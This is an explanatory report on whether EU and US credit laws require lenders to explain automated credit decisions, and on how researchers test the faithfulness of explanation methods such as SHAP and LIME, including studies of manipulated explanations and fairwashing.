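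### Whether a company must stop using a system it cannot explain

None of these laws expressly requires a company to abandon a system it cannot explain, though the GDPR comes closest. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let people contest the decision. The Court held that people cannot do this without understanding the reasons for the decision. If so, a company that cannot give reasons fails a condition for automating the decision.

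This implies a condition that the company must meet before it fully automates its decisions. The company could instead keep the same model and have an employee make the decisions, with the score as one piece of evidence among several. For loans, it would still have to provide an explanation, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever automated processing is involved. The directive could therefore set a stricter condition for use than the GDPR, but only if the explanation it requires must include the reasons for an individual score. Górski finds the directive's wording so vague that lenders might read it as requiring anything from a statement that they used AI to a full set of formulas.

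The Court's acceptance of counterfactuals also makes the requirement easier to meet. The boosted-tree lender can produce one by rerunning its model with changed inputs. If that is enough, the GDPR excludes hardly any model that a company can rerun. It would mainly be a problem for companies that have lost the version they used, or that bought a score from a supplier who will not help.

Authorities can stop a system. Under the GDPR, they can ban a company from processing data in a particular way and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In CK's case, the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more but did not order it to stop scoring people. A company that expects the same treatment has much more reason to improve its letters than to change its model.

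Article 86 does even less to prevent the use of a system that cannot be explained. A deployer could explain that the system estimated the risk of non-payment and that the company refused the contract because the estimate was above its limit. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but gives no reason for the estimate. In Colorado, a company that could not identify the principal factors behind an output could not offer the human review the law describes. But it owes that review only where it is commercially reasonable, and could argue that reviewing its system's decisions is not.

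### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Some critics think these laws require the wrong kind of explanation. Górski argues that a technical explanation shows how a system reached a result, whereas a customer who is refused credit needs to know whether the result was justified. Judges justify their rulings by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, and Górski wants lenders to do the same. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) likewise finds a gap between what explanation methods produce and what lawyers mean by giving reasons.

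Part of Górski's evidence comes from studies in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP and were unsure how to interpret it. That output included passages with the most influential words marked, and interpreting these is a different task from reading a letter about a loan. The studies support the claim that raw output from these methods is a poor explanation for a layperson, and the Court of Justice has already said much the same about formulas.

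Someone can write a convincing justification after a decision without knowing why the model refused the applicant. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, but recognises that they may state false information as fact and proposes adding logical rules written by experts. Even with those rules, a letter could give sound reasons for a refusal when the model had refused the applicant for a bad reason. The GDPR guards against this by requiring the company to describe what it "actually applied".

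Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the criticism more precise in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above a threshold, τ. It calculates the estimate, p̂(x̃), by applying its model p̂ to the data x̃ in its files. By the lender's own standard, the correct decision would use p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true data. A refusal is wrong by that standard if p̂(x̃) is below τ but p(x) is above it.

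An explanation can give a refused loan applicant grounds for suspicion without proving that the lender should reverse the refusal. If a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would have been approved, and the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the model's estimates may well be wrong for her case or similar ones, though perhaps not by enough to change her result.

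Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give her a stronger case. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender's usual training process could have produced 100 models of similar accuracy, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. This disagreement shows that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices in training. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This 30% is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her.

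She could also present facts that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might show early drafts of an essay. Article 22(3) already lets people express their point of view, and Freiesleben and colleagues read this as including such evidence. But the lender has no model that includes the new facts, so the two sides have to negotiate how much weight to give them.

The case for explanations is strongest for the remaining kind of evidence, wrong data. If the loan applicant can prove that she closed two of her eight credit lines, the lender can correct the figure and see that she qualifies. She does not need to show that the model is flawed or that its criteria are unfair. The lender can hardly object to the result without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people both their data and a limited ability to test the model with different values.

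Strictly, a person finds the error by checking her data, not by reading the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice placed the right to check personal data in the opening words of Article 15(1), separate from the right to an explanation. A copy of her file may therefore be enough if the model has few inputs, but if it has hundreds, she still needs a faithful explanation to show her which ones to check. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law and found the methods lacking, especially in correctness and in showing how confident one can be in their explanations. Rerunning the model to test a single change avoids that problem, because the result comes from the model itself.

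A decision can be unjustified even when the data is correct and the explanation is faithful. The Vienna court's expert listed CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. If her address had lowered the score, she would have had no error to correct, and rerunning the model with another address would only have confirmed the reason. She would have had to argue that a company should not judge her by where she lives. A loan applicant could base that argument on Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

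## Do US credit-denial rules forbid models that cannot be explained?

No US statute expressly forbids lenders from using a model that nobody can explain. But a lender that refuses an application must give specific and accurate reasons, whatever technology it used. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB inferred from this duty that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving such reasons. It has since withdrawn the circular, so whether that restriction still applies depends on the wording of the law itself.

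### What a lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to require creditors to give reasons for denying credit. The details are in Regulation B, which the CFPB now administers along with an official commentary.

The duty begins when a lender takes an adverse action. This usually means refusing an application, but it also includes closing an existing account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Even closing a credit card because the customer has moved out of the issuer's area counts, unless the card agreement provided for it, according to the commentary reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. A response to an enquiry can also count. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the commentary on notices, gives the example of someone who asks a bank about a mortgage. If the bank looks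 at her record and tells her that her bankruptcy would prevent approval, it has refused an application.

Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. The adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer. If both use all the time they are allowed, she may not learn the reasons until four months after she completed her application.

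The lender must state its principal reasons for the denial specifically. Under Regulation B, it cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The law sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary discourages giving more than four because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become the usual limit. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

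The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The loan applicant with eight credit lines on file could receive a letter that listed "number of open accounts". The lender would not have to tell her how many accounts it had counted, whether it wanted more or fewer, or what number would have got her the loan. A US lender therefore does not have to give her a counterfactual explanation, and it can give less detail than the GDPR requires of a company.

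The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) fills part of this gap. If a lender relies even partly on a report from a credit bureau, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, its date and source, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score (Federal Reserve Board, *FRB's Final Adverse Action Rules*, 2011). It must add a fifth if the number of recent credit checks was a key factor. The applicant could see "number of open accounts" in her letter, order her report and find the two credit lines she had closed.

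The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) helps an applicant check for a mistake only when the mistake is in a report that somebody else supplied. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant's rights after a lender reviews her rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a reporting company sold the record to the lender, the lender must identify that company. If the applicant provided her own rent receipts and the lender misread them, the FCRA gives her no report to check, and she has only the reasons in her denial letter.

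A lender cannot meet its ECOA duty by copying the FCRA key factors. Those factors explain the applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her for another reason. For example, an applicant with an excellent score might have recent credit checks among her key factors even though the lender turned her down because her income was too low.

A lender also cannot avoid giving reasons by having an employee make the decision, as a company sometimes can under the GDPR. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. If a scoring system refuses the applicant before an officer sees her file, the reasons must come from the scoring system. Some lenders approve high scores, refuse low ones and send the applications in between to an officer. If the officer refuses one of those, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment.

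### How a lender chooses the principal reasons

A scorecard may have 20 factors, and a refused applicant may have lost points on most of them. The commentary accepts various ways of choosing the principal reasons and describes two. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for a comparison group. That group can be either applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or all applicants.

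The choice of group can change the answer. Suppose a lender scores people on card use, length of credit history and recent inquiries (credit checks by other lenders). More points are better here, unlike on the five-line card, and the pass mark is 98.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
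| Length of history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 30 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 100 | 55 | 88 | 43 |

Her main problem is card use when she is compared with people who barely passed, but when she is compared with everyone, it is the length of her credit history, and card use ranks last. Her data, her score and the model are the same in both comparisons, and both answers comply with the commentary.

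If there were three factors, the lender could list them all, and the two letters would differ only in the order of the factors. With 20 factors and room for four reasons, the letters could name different factors. One applicant might then pay down her cards while another with the same record waited for her credit history to lengthen.

She could not learn from either letter what it would take to get the loan. She is 53 points short of the pass mark, and closing the largest gap in the table would gain her only 25. If she matched the average applicant on every factor, she would score 88 and the lender would still refuse her. Comparing her with people who barely passed is more useful for this purpose, because the gaps add up to roughly the 53 points she needs. The commentary does not recommend that method over others.

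### Choosing reasons from a black-box model

Both methods require a model that gives each factor its own points. The lender ranks the factors by *b* − *s*, where *s* is the applicant's score on a factor and *b* is the comparison group's average. A boosted-tree model has no separate *s* for card use, because the effect of card use depends on the applicant's other inputs.

The lender can use SHAP to produce a substitute. On a scorecard that simply adds up points, SHAP gives gaps of exactly the same size as the commentary's methods if the lender uses the same comparison group. On a boosted-tree model, SHAP also has to divide the effects of combinations of inputs among the individual inputs. Suppose high card use lowers an applicant's score by 20 points only if she has a short credit history. SHAP splits those 20 points between the two factors by a mathematical rule, and another reasonable rule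 might split them differently.

The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method it describes. A lender with a scorecard can check this by running its own method and one of those two, then comparing the lists of reasons. The boosted-tree lender cannot run either of the two on its model, so it has to argue in principle that SHAP is close enough.

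The lender must also decide how to group the model's inputs. For example, six of the model's 500 features might measure card balances and each lower the applicant's score by 4 points, while one measure of credit history lowers it by 10. Credit history ranks first if the lender ranks each feature separately, but card balances rank first if it adds them together, because they total 24 points. The commentary has no rule on grouping, so two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different reasons, and both could reasonably defend their choice.

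The accuracy requirement still means that a lender's denial letter cannot name a factor that its model did not use, or leave out one that any sensible method would rank near the top. Within those limits, the lender has a good deal of choice about which factors to name.

### The CFPB's two circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB reasoned that because lenders must give reasons for denying credit, they may not use a model whose denials they cannot explain. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The agency relied partly on Congress's aims for the notices, which invented reasons would not serve. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their denials, and to help rejected applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes.

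The circular's footnote on validating post hoc explanation methods left lenders a way to keep using complex models, but the CFPB did not specify a test, an acceptable error rate or who should validate the methods. The boosted-tree lender might have checked that its stated reasons moved the score in the expected direction and considered that enough. A stricter lender might have required several methods to agree on the leading reason before sending a denial letter.

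Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with lenders that may know the real reason for a decision but send the customer a vaguer one. Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, such as insufficient income for the amount requested, and many lenders tick the nearest box. The regulation already warned that this is not enough if the listed reasons are not the ones the lender used, and the circular applied that rule to newer kinds of data. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the lender could not tick the box for insufficient income, even if it believed that people in her profession earn less. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business.

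This matters for models with hundreds of unusual inputs. A lender could run a faithful feature attribution, find that the main factor was spending at a particular kind of shop, and then lose that detail by converting the result into a standard phrase. The applicant would get a misleading letter even though the explanation method had worked.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The agency did not announce that lenders could now use models they could not explain.

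### Whether the implied gate survives

The argument that US credit-denial rules forbid unexplainable models rests mostly on the text of the law. Under ECOA, a statement of reasons is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". A lender must provide this statement for every refusal or on request, and it cannot do so if it cannot find the reasons. The circular stated this conclusion but did not create the duty, so lenders' obligations did not change when it was withdrawn.

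A lender gains little from the fact that the word "accurately" is in the commentary, not the statute. If card use did not affect the decision, it was not a reason "for the adverse action taken", however specifically the letter describes it. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), holding that a lender had not met its duty by telling an applicant that his credit references were insufficient.

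Courts also have less reason than before to follow the CFPB when it changes its position. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell on a different part of Regulation B, points out that the courts now decide what ECOA means. Judges owe no deference to the withdrawn circular either, though its argument may still persuade them.

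The opposing argument is that the duty exists but probably excludes few models. The commentary lets lenders choose among methods for identifying the reasons for a denial and does not require them to explain how a factor affected the decision. A lender can get a ranked list of inputs from almost any model that scores structured data, and the law requires little more than the top of that list. The CFPB cited this flexibility in a July 2020 blog post that encouraged lenders to consider AI. Without the 2022 footnote, no CFPB guidance explicitly states that a lender must validate the list.

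Regulation B also excuses inadvertent errors, such as a computer malfunction or a miscalculation, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A lender that had tested its method could try to use this defence for an occasional wrong letter. The defence would be much harder to use for a lender that had never checked whether its reasons were right, because the errors would come from its procedures.

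Some lenders might use a black-box model only to approve the strongest applicants automatically and have a loan officer consider everyone else, so that no one could blame the model for a refusal. This may not remove the need to explain the model, because an applicant it does not approve has lost the easiest route to a loan. She resembles an applicant with a middling score, for whom the commentary requires reasons from both the model and the officer.

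The legal argument that the rules require some explainability before use is therefore strong, but the requirement is narrow. It bars a lender from using a model to refuse credit if the lender has no sound way to identify the main factors behind the refusal. It probably does not bar boosted trees or neural networks as a class. Its scope depends on how closely a stated reason must match the model's behaviour, which neither the statute nor the regulation specifies. The CFPB could also narrow the requirement by rewriting the notice rules or the commentary, but this would require a public rulemaking and could be challenged in court.

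### Regulation B in 2026

In April 2026, the CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B, adopting the changes as proposed after about 64,500 public comments. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. It narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. Its largest change concerns disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms people of one race, sex or other protected group without adequate justification. For almost 50 years, Regulation B had treated this as a possible violation of ECOA even if the lender did not intend it, but it now states that ECOA does not cover such claims.

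The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the rule does not change the section on adverse action notices. The center is an advocacy group that opposes the rule's changes, so it has no motive to understate them. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

The changes still make the notices less useful against discrimination. Suppose a model lowers scores for applicants who move often, and this affects one racial group far more than others. An accurate letter would give "length of residence" as the reason. Under the old rule, a regulator could have collected many such letters, compared the groups and asked the lender to justify the factor. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender deliberately designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.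 Even accurate letters would almost never be enough to prove that intent.

Before the rule took effect, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate-impact claims are still possible over mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, and under some states' laws. NCLC notes that New York's financial regulator has written to lenders to remind them of the state's law.

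### Who still enforces the notice rule

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reported. In 2023, when he was the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, he said that a model's lack of explainability increased the risks of using it for credit decisions, and told banks that supervisors would check banks' controls, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

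Barr no longer runs supervision, and his warning did not change any rule. His successor, Michelle Bowman, has put more emphasis on how AI could help borrowers. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July her view that banks should decide how best to use new technology. FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI* recounts her argument that AI could expand access to credit for people on lower and moderate incomes, though she treated systems that directly affect credit decisions as a more serious matter. Neither Barr's position, Bowman's, nor SR 26-2 relieves a bank of its duty to give reasons.

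Several federal agencies enforce that duty, and the denial notice must name the one responsible for the lender. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) lists the agencies by type of lender. The CFPB covers banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator divide the smaller ones, and the Federal Trade Commission covers most finance companies and retailers.

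The CFPB has the broadest authority, but in July 2025 Congress almost halved the cap on its funding. The agency also withdrew a 2022 interpretation that supported states' power to enforce federal consumer finance law. States can still argue that the statute itself gives them that power, or use their own consumer protection laws.

An applicant can also bring her own lawsuit against the lender within five years. If she wins, she can recover her losses and legal fees, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. A missing notice is easy to prove, but to prove that the stated reasons were wrong, she would need evidence of how the model scored her, which usually only the lender or its supplier has.

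## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Even with full access to a lender's model, an applicant could not check her denial letter by comparing the two, because a boosted-tree model or a neural network contains no list of reasons. Researchers instead test an explanation by changing the inputs it names, scrambling the model, planting a known cause, or checking whether a reader can predict the model's output on new cases. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and still mislead.

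### Changing the inputs named as important

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a deletion test as removing inputs one at a time, from the highest ranked down, and recording how quickly the prediction falls. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and adds the real values back in the same order, which should make the prediction rise quickly. The area under each curve gives the explanation a score, which the tester can compare with the score of a random ordering without knowing in advance which inputs mattered.

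Removing an input is difficult because most models need a value for every input. The tester has to substitute another value, and the choice can change which explanation does better. Suppose a model adds three points for each late payment and one for each recent credit check, and an applicant has one late payment and five checks. Setting the checks to zero removes five points and setting the late payments to zero removes three, so an explanation that ranks the checks first does better. If the tester instead adds the same small amount to each input, late payments change the score three times as much, so an explanation that ranks them first does better. Both explanations are right about the model, but the first ranks inputs by how many points they added to this applicant's score, and the second by how much the score changes when each input changes by the same amount.

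Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this happens with linear models in general. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images, and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's training images. Lending data has the same problem. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves her large mortgage in place, the model scores an unrealistic applicant, and that score may reveal little about real ones. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement that removes information with less distortion, but it does not eliminate the trade-off between the two.

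A poor score can reflect the test as much as the explanation. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP, a popular explanation method, had a lower average insertion score than a random ordering. But the paper proposes a rival to SHAP, and its test replaced inputs with random numbers.

A high score on a faithfulness test is weaker evidence once developers have tuned their method to that test, and a regulator would want to check the method in some other way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, optimises explanations directly for their insertion and deletion scores. It evaluates them with two kinds of replacement for the missing parts of the input, because the scores are sensitive to that choice.

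### Scrambling the model and planting a known cause

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. According to Picard and colleagues, Adebayo's team gradually randomised a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and also trained networks on random labels, which left nothing real to learn. If a heatmap of an image looks much the same after either change, it describes the image rather than the network. Some widely used methods failed this test.

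A lender could run a version of this check on boosted trees by shuffling the records of who repaid and retraining the model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* by Bordt and colleagues reports that, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. SHAP may have described both classifiers correctly, but a reader could not have told from the explanations which one had learned anything.

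This check catches only explanations that ignore the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the extreme case of an "explanation" that repeats the model's output. It would pass the check because it would change whenever the model changed, but it would tell people nothing new.

A researcher can better check an explanation if she builds the model herself and knows what causes its decisions. She could make a model that refuses everyone with more than seven credit lines, then see whether the explanation names credit lines. But a method that succeeds with one rule may fail on a model with 500 interacting inputs. For a more realistic test, a lender could add an invented input to its own training data, making that input decide the outcome for some borrowers, and retrain. This would still test the method on a retrained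 copy rather than the model the lender uses to refuse people.

The scores used in such tests can also hide errors. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, compare two linear models with two inputs each, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. Common scores depend only on whether an explanation puts the inputs in the right order with the right signs, so the same explanation scores well for both models, even though the larger weight is 2.3 times the smaller in one and 1.7 times in the other.

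### Predicting the model's output on new cases

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. A tester can show people explanations of some decisions, ask them to predict others, and compare their answers with those of people who saw no explanations. This measures whether explanations help people predict decisions, which matters to an applicant, but it doesn't separate faithfulness from clarity. People may do badly with an accurate explanation because it is too complicated, or do well with a poor one because they guessed sensibly.

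In a test called AXE, Rawal and colleagues replaced the human reader with a simple algorithm. The algorithm takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar to the applicant on those inputs alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the applicant. The more often the prediction is right, the better the explanation scores. Because AXE uses only real cases, it avoids the unrealistic inputs that spoil deletion tests.

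Correlated inputs can make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. Suppose a model uses income but not rent, and people with higher incomes nearly always pay higher rent. An explanation that names rent would predict the model's outputs almost as well as one that names income. But if an applicant acted on it by moving to a flat with a different rent, her score would not change.

### How SHAP divides a risk between two warning signs

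SHAP has a precise definition, so it is possible to calculate an attribution that is correct and see what an applicant would learn from it. The method borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values, so the second bracket is the change in output when input *j* is added to *S*. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j* when inputs are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *j* makes over all possible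 orders.

Suppose a model looks for two warning signs, a recent missed payment and a nearly full credit card. It puts the risk of default at 0.4 when both are present and at 0.1 otherwise. An applicant has both. Taking the absence of both signs as the starting point, *v* is 0.1 for the empty set, 0.1 for the missed payment alone, 0.1 for the full card alone and 0.4 for the two together. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so the missed payment receives

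½ × (0.1 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15

The full card also receives 0.15 by the same calculation. The two values add up to 0.3, the gap between the applicant's risk and the starting point, as the definition requires. But removing either sign would lower her risk by the full 0.3.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.2. If the applicant reads 0.15 as the benefit of paying down her card, she will expect her risk to fall to 0.25 and the lender to refuse her again. She may wait years for the missed payment to drop off her record, even though paying down the card would be enough to get her the loan straight away.

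Two other models would give her the same risk and the same attributions:

| How the model treats the signs | Risk with neither | Risk with one | Risk with both | SHAP value of each sign | Risk after she removes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs needed to raise the risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Each sign adds to the risk | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Either sign enough to raise the risk | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

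Removing one sign would get her the loan under the first model in the table but not under the others, and she cannot tell from the SHAP values which model the lender uses. The values divide up a difference that already exists, but they do not predict what would happen if she changed something.

SHAP's explanation also depends on its starting point, just as a scorecard's depends on the comparison group. SHAP fills in the inputs outside *S* with values from a reference group of other people. If everyone in that group has a missed payment but no full card, then under the model that needs both signs, SHAP assigns the whole 0.3 to the full card and nothing to the missed payment. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP can draw the filled-in values from everyone in the group or only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs in *S*. Standard software usually draws from everyone because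 that is easier to calculate.

### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods define importance differently, so they often give different answers about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were less concerned about the exact numbers than about whether the methods gave the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another counted it as a reason to grant it.

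Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. In most comparisons, the two methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP ranked regions of photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

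In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. A lender's staff could easily do the same, and the explanation in each letter would then depend partly on which tool somebody preferred.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the case of the two warning signs, a method that removes one sign at a time would report 0.3 for each, while SHAP reports 0.15. Both numbers are correct because the methods measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can reduce by training the model differently. That could save a lender from choosing between conflicting lists, but two methods can agree and both be poor guides to what an applicant should change.

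### What the impossibility theorems prove

The three models in the table show that models with the same SHAP values can behave very differently. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind for any attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a reference group. It is linear if, for a model that adds together a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

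The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference group includes values further away. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, so it would cover income but not a yes-or-no warning sign. The theorem also assumes that the model could come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

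Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Under these assumptions, for any attribution that income might receive, there is a model with that attribution in which the score rises with income nearby, and another in which it falls. The attribution therefore cannot tell her which kind of model she faces. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of a test's sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which it gives the right answer in each of the two situations. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

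specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than random guessing, but real training might rarely produce models on which they fail this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions could reveal which inputs the model responded to and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, sometimes did much better on the simpler tabular data.

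They propose deciding on the question first, then answering it directly by running the model many times with changed inputs. They calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs could detect more than 90% of the cases where a small change matters, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. A computer can do this quickly for a credit model. But the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a lender whose model has 500 inputs would have to ask narrower questions.

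In 2025, Günther and colleagues extended the pessimistic result to decision trees and to more kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of models the lender might be using, and they measure this by how well the remaining models can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative about trees of unlimited size but informative about shallow ones. A counterfactual is uninformative about an arbitrary smooth model because it reveals the answer at one other point and nothing about the points around it. It becomes informative if the lender also discloses how sharply the score can change. These results concern what an applicant can learn about the model in general. She still learns something useful if the lender truthfully tells her that she would qualify with seven credit lines.

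*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which arises when a model is retrained. When two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, one model may rely more on the first and an equally good model more on the second. A ranking of the inputs that stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares a tie. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across them and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

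Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. This is a sensible way to describe what a type of model generally relies on. It suits a refusal letter less well, because only one model refused the applicant, and the average may not describe that model. If it relied on income and the other 24 mostly relied on the debt ratio, a faithful letter should name income. The GDPR's requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" supports this too. The stated reason may therefore change when the lender retrains its model and still be faithful each time.

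### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

All of this assumes that whoever produces the explanation wants to get it right. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself. Each choice can change the explanation and still look reasonable to an outsider.

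The bank has many ways to do this without falsifying anything. On a public dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also compared two kinds of model that made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, and found that SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. A bank could pick the model whose explanations suited it better, and hardly any of its decisions would change.

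Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided people's cases purely by race or sex but received innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. This is possible because both methods probe a model with artificial inputs, on which it can behave differently than it does with real people. Many simple models can closely imitate a black box, and *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a dishonest company can choose one that looks fairer than the black box and present it as the explanation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such an explanation can also justify unfair decisions about new people, which makes the deception harder to detect.

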